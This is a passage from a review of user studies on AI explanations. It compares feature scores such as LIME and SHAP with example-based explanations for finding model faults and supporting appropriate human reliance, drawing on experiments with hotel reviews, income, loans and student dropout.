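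So people preferred the explanation that misled them more often, and the first experiment's results did not predict this. Buçinca and colleagues suspect mental effort is the reason. Predicting the AI's answers forced people to study the explanations, and 61% said the ingredient lists took more thought. People judging the meals themselves could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation.

A third study supports this account. Eleven people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as in the first experiment. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention, so think-aloud studies may overstate how carefully people use explanations in everyday work.

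### Finding a model's faults

The best-known early evidence that feature scores reveal a model's faults comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as huskies or wolves. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned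 the snow.

The study had no comparison group, so part of the change may have come from taking a second look at two revealing mistakes. It also tested only a bad classifier, so anything that made the students more suspicious would have moved their trust in the right direction. The study therefore cannot show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones. It also didn't compare LIME with examples. Looking at the training photographs, which had snow behind every wolf, might have exposed the fault just as quickly.

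Another experiment in the same paper did include a better model. The newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers was right on 94.0% of held-back posts but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. A version trained without many of the misleading words was right on 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the pages. Accuracy on the posts alone would have favoured the worse classifier. Online workers who were not machine-learning experts compared explanations of six posts from each classifier, and most picked the better classifier.

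In another experiment, workers deleted words that seemed irrelevant to the topic. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites.

Simone Stumpf's lecture slides *Explainable AI* describe a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which 77 people had half an hour to improve a program that classified messages about hockey and baseball. Forty used a version that explained its classifications and let them correct its reasons. They reached 85% accuracy after adjusting 47 messages, while the others reached 77% after labelling 182. The group with explanations also scored higher on a test of how the program worked, 15.8 against 10.4. These differences cannot be attributed to the explanations alone, because only this group had the additional ways of correcting the program.

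The slides also summarise a 2009 comparison of three kinds of explanation for message classification. People understood rules best and key words fairly well, but had serious trouble with explanations based on similar messages. Similarly, students in the study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues found few planted clues when they saw whole training reviews, and many more when the important words were marked. The evidence suggests that explanations are better for finding faults when they point to particular features, whether in the subject or in a training example.

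### Deciding with scores or with examples

The broadest evidence on decisions is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reports its finding that adding explanations to an AI's advice did not significantly improve people's decisions. This result deserves more weight than any single experiment, but an average over many tasks can hide gains on some and losses on others. The experiments that compare feature scores with examples found both.

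Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A linear classifier was right about 87% of the reviews. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each:

| Shown with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
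| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The highlighting marked the ten words with the largest weights but did not show whether those words suggested a genuine or a fake review. When workers saw explanations without the prediction, highlighting helped slightly, and showing similar reviews made no significant difference.

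These results seem to favour feature scores, but they say little about appropriate reliance. Workers who saw highlighted words followed 78.7% of the predictions. Someone who followed that share at random and rejected the rest would be right in

0.787 · 0.87 + 0.213 · 0.13 = 71.2%

of cases, and the workers were right in 72.5%. Almost all of their success therefore came from how often they followed an accurate model, and very little from knowing when to follow it. Even highlighting random words made people follow the model more often than showing the prediction alone.

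In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) measured reliance more directly. In their experiments, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 predicted whether an area's main tree was spruce or fir. For each of 32 cases, participants made a first prediction, saw the model's prediction, and made a final one. They saw no explanation, one of two kinds of feature scores, nearest neighbours, or counterfactuals. The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the two tasks.

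Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, summarise Wang and Yin's result as showing that feature scores support appropriate reliance better than examples do. In their own experiment, examples did better than feature scores. Most of the 26 participants had experience with machine learning. Half judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. The models were random forests.

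Participants judged 16 cases alone and then judged them again with the model's predictions, thinking aloud. For half of the cases they saw LIME scores. For the other half they saw the two nearest training instances, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The counts that Chen and colleagues report give these shares of correct decisions:

| Cases | Alone | With feature scores | With examples |
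|---|---|---|---|
| Income, model right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, model wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Profession, model right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Profession, model wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

Both kinds of explanation helped when the model was right. When it was wrong, people who saw feature scores did much worse than they had alone, and people who saw examples did about as well as before. With examples, participants were right 71% of the time on both tasks, while the model was right in about 62.5% of these cases. This was complementary performance, meaning that people with the model's help did better than either people or the model alone.

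The examples helped mainly by showing where the model made mistakes. The model had misclassified both neighbours in 23 of the cases it got wrong, and participants answered 20 of those correctly. They answered only 14 of the other 55 cases it got wrong correctly. Two misclassified neighbours were a reliable sign of a mistake, because the model never misclassified both when it was right about the case itself.

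A designer could add the same warning to feature scores, for example by reporting the model's average error on similar cases, as Rosaler and colleagues did for bond prices. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for the value of knowing the model's record on similar cases than for the value of examples themselves.

The complementary performance also depended on the choice of cases, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included many of the model's mistakes. On new data, the income model was right 80.8% of the time. If participants had seen that share of correct predictions and been as accurate as before on each type of case, they would have been right 80.7% of the time with examples and 73.1% with scores. They would still have done better with examples than with scores, but no longer better than the model alone. For professions, the figures are 75.8% with examples, 73.0% with scores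 and 75.4% for the model alone. All these figures are rough because there were so few participants.

Feature scores again did better in a 2023 study of stock trading by Cau and co-workers. According to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), the study's main result was that when the model was confident but wrong, people followed it more often if they saw similar examples than if they saw feature scores or rules.

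In Cau and Spano's own study, 288 participants accepted or rejected eight loan applications. They saw no advice, advice alone, or advice with one of four explanations: SHAP scores, three nearest neighbours, a rule, or three counterfactuals. The advice came from a random forest that was 83% accurate on test data but right about only five of the eight applications. The researchers had expected participants to decide most accurately with SHAP scores, but the effect did not reach their significance threshold.

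In one of many exploratory tests, counterfactuals seemed to improve people's accuracy, apparently because they made better decisions when the model was wrong. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores, so here too, the explanation that was easier to understand may not have been the one that led to more accurate decisions. Another study would have to confirm the accuracy result.

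Cau and Spano also examined whether explanations work better for people with a high need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. They found no significant difference in accuracy or perceived difficulty between high and low scorers. The model's stated confidence mattered much more. When it was high, people followed the advice more often and found the decisions easier.

### Why the results conflict

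Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, attribute the mixed findings to differences in tasks and experimental set-ups. One difference that is easy to miss is what the examples revealed about the model:

| Study | Examples | What they revealed about its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one | almost nothing |
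| Buçinca and colleagues | four meals that the AI treated as similar | visible confusions, such as churros taken for sweet potato fries |
| Chen and colleagues | two neighbours with predictions and true answers | whether the model was wrong about them |
| Cau and Spano | three neighbours with the model's predictions | very little |

Examples helped people overrule the model in the two studies where the examples exposed its mistakes, but had no clear advantage in the other two. The four studies differ in many other ways, so they cannot prove that exposing mistakes made the difference, but the think-aloud comments in Chen and colleagues' study support this explanation. Most participants were eager to discredit a prediction once they saw that the model had been wrong about both neighbours.

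How often the model is right also affects which explanation appears to work best, because a tendency to follow the model can look like a success in one experiment and overreliance in another. In Chen and colleagues' study, feature scores were more persuasive than examples. When participants had been wrong on their own and the model was right, they ended up with the right answer in 71% of income cases and 72% of profession cases with scores, compared with 67% and 58% with examples. Such persuasion raises accuracy if the model is right 87% of the time, as in Lai and Tan's study, but does harm if the model is wrong in six cases out of sixteen.

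Domain knowledge matters because a feature score shows what the model relied on, but readers have to judge whether that makes sense. Most people have some idea whether a defendant's earlier convictions should count, but few know how soil or altitude affects which trees grow in a forest. Cau and Spano report that in Wang and Yin's later work, scores for each feature's contribution did best on several measures when people knew something about the subject. In Chen and colleagues' study, participants sometimes gave up a correct judgement about income after seeing feature scores. In five of eight such cases, they said they had only a weak sense of the answer and deferred to the model.

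The type of data affects how much work the examples require. People can see at a glance that churros are not sweet potato fries, but to compare hotel reviews they have to read two more texts and decide which similarities matter. In a table, they have to compare every column. Cau and Spano therefore highlighted the values that differed between each neighbour and the applicant, but some participants still said the examples lacked detail.

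Ahn and colleagues asked people which explanations they preferred, while the Comparables XAI study tested how well people estimated real prices and salaries. Neither result shows whether people would overrule a wrong prediction.

### How much an explanation could help

An experiment may find no benefit because people used the explanation badly, or because there was little to gain. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker could do if they knew how every piece of information relates to the right answer and always chose the best action.

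Let R₀ be the ideal decision-maker's expected score without any information about the individual case, and R_X the score with all the features of the case. The largest possible gain is

Δ = R_X − R₀

For example, if half of all hotel reviews are fake, R₀ is 50%, because someone who never reads the reviews can do no better than give the same answer every time.

The explanation does not appear in this formula. A method computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, so someone who already makes perfect use of the features learns nothing new from it. Explanations can help only because people do not use the features perfectly. A score or an example may make information already there easier to notice or apply.

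Guo and colleagues compare the possible gain with two other quantities. The first is the part of the gain that people's own decisions leave unused, which is R_X minus the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach by seeing only those decisions. The second is how much people actually improve when they receive the explanation. If the first is close to zero, no explanation can help much. If the first is large and the second is small, people are failing to use information they have.

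Their reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment found a great deal of room for improvement. Their rounded figures imply a possible gain of about 50 percentage points, of which people's decisions without explanations captured about a fifth. Adding explanations to the prediction raised people's accuracy by the following amounts:

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
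| Highlighted words | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Randomly highlighted words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

People thus achieved at most about a quarter of the possible improvement on their own decisions. Most of that gain also appeared when the highlighted words were random. This fits the calculation from Lai and Tan's own figures, which suggested that people mainly followed the model more often. Because the intervals overlap, it is uncertain whether the choice of words or examples made any difference.

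A second reanalysis used data from a study in which Bansal and colleagues asked people whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative, which most people can tell by reading them. The explanations, which highlighted words in the reviews, contained hardly any useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted this by first testing a few people without explanations.

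They also compared feature scores with examples on a medical task, where a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the explanation would do better with a nearest neighbour than with LIME or SHAP scores, whether the neighbour had the same predicted outcome or a different one. But all four explanations contained much less information than the patient's full record, and the comparison did not test whether doctors would use any of them well.

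These estimates depend on how the researchers simplify the data. With long texts or X-ray images, every case is unique, so an ideal decision-maker could memorise the right answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the results on data they had held back. A different grouping could change the estimated limit. The estimate is still useful because readers can compare a gain of 10 points with it.

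### How closely people look

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that participants often did not read the explanations they were shown. Like most researchers who study explanations, they had assumed that participants would. The participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw which features mattered, shown as a bar chart, a text or highlighting in the data table.

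In one round of the study, an explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Only 13% of participants who had passed an ordinary attention check followed it. This overstates how often people fail to read explanations, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and participants had little reason to read on. But response times also suggest that participants often didn't read carefully. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

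The participants were still trying. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, and quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones. But the AI was right about 11 of the 15 students (73%), so people with its help did no better than the AI alone.

Participants spent about twice as long on the AI's suggestion when it contradicted their first choice. In those cases, they changed their minds 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Participants changed their minds more often with texts and bar charts than with highlighting or no explanation, but their decisions did not necessarily improve. Among people with no experience of AI who read texts, participants switched to the AI's answer in 77% of cases where it was right and 73% where it was wrong.

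The comparison between formats is uncertain because Spillner and colleagues changed the AI between the two rounds. In the first round, which tested highlighting, they chose the AI's suggestions in advance and made explanations to fit them. In the second, which added texts and bar charts, they used a real model and SHAP scores.

People may not realize how little they use explanations. Cau and Spano's participants ranked the explanation as the second most important thing on the screen, after the details of the loan application and ahead of the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy. But when the model's confidence was high, they ranked these three above the explanation.

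One way to make people think harder is to have them decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other such designs in 2021. Spillner and colleagues report that the designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but that participants liked them less. Deciding first may also make people stick with their own mistakes. In the dropout study, the longer participants had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed.
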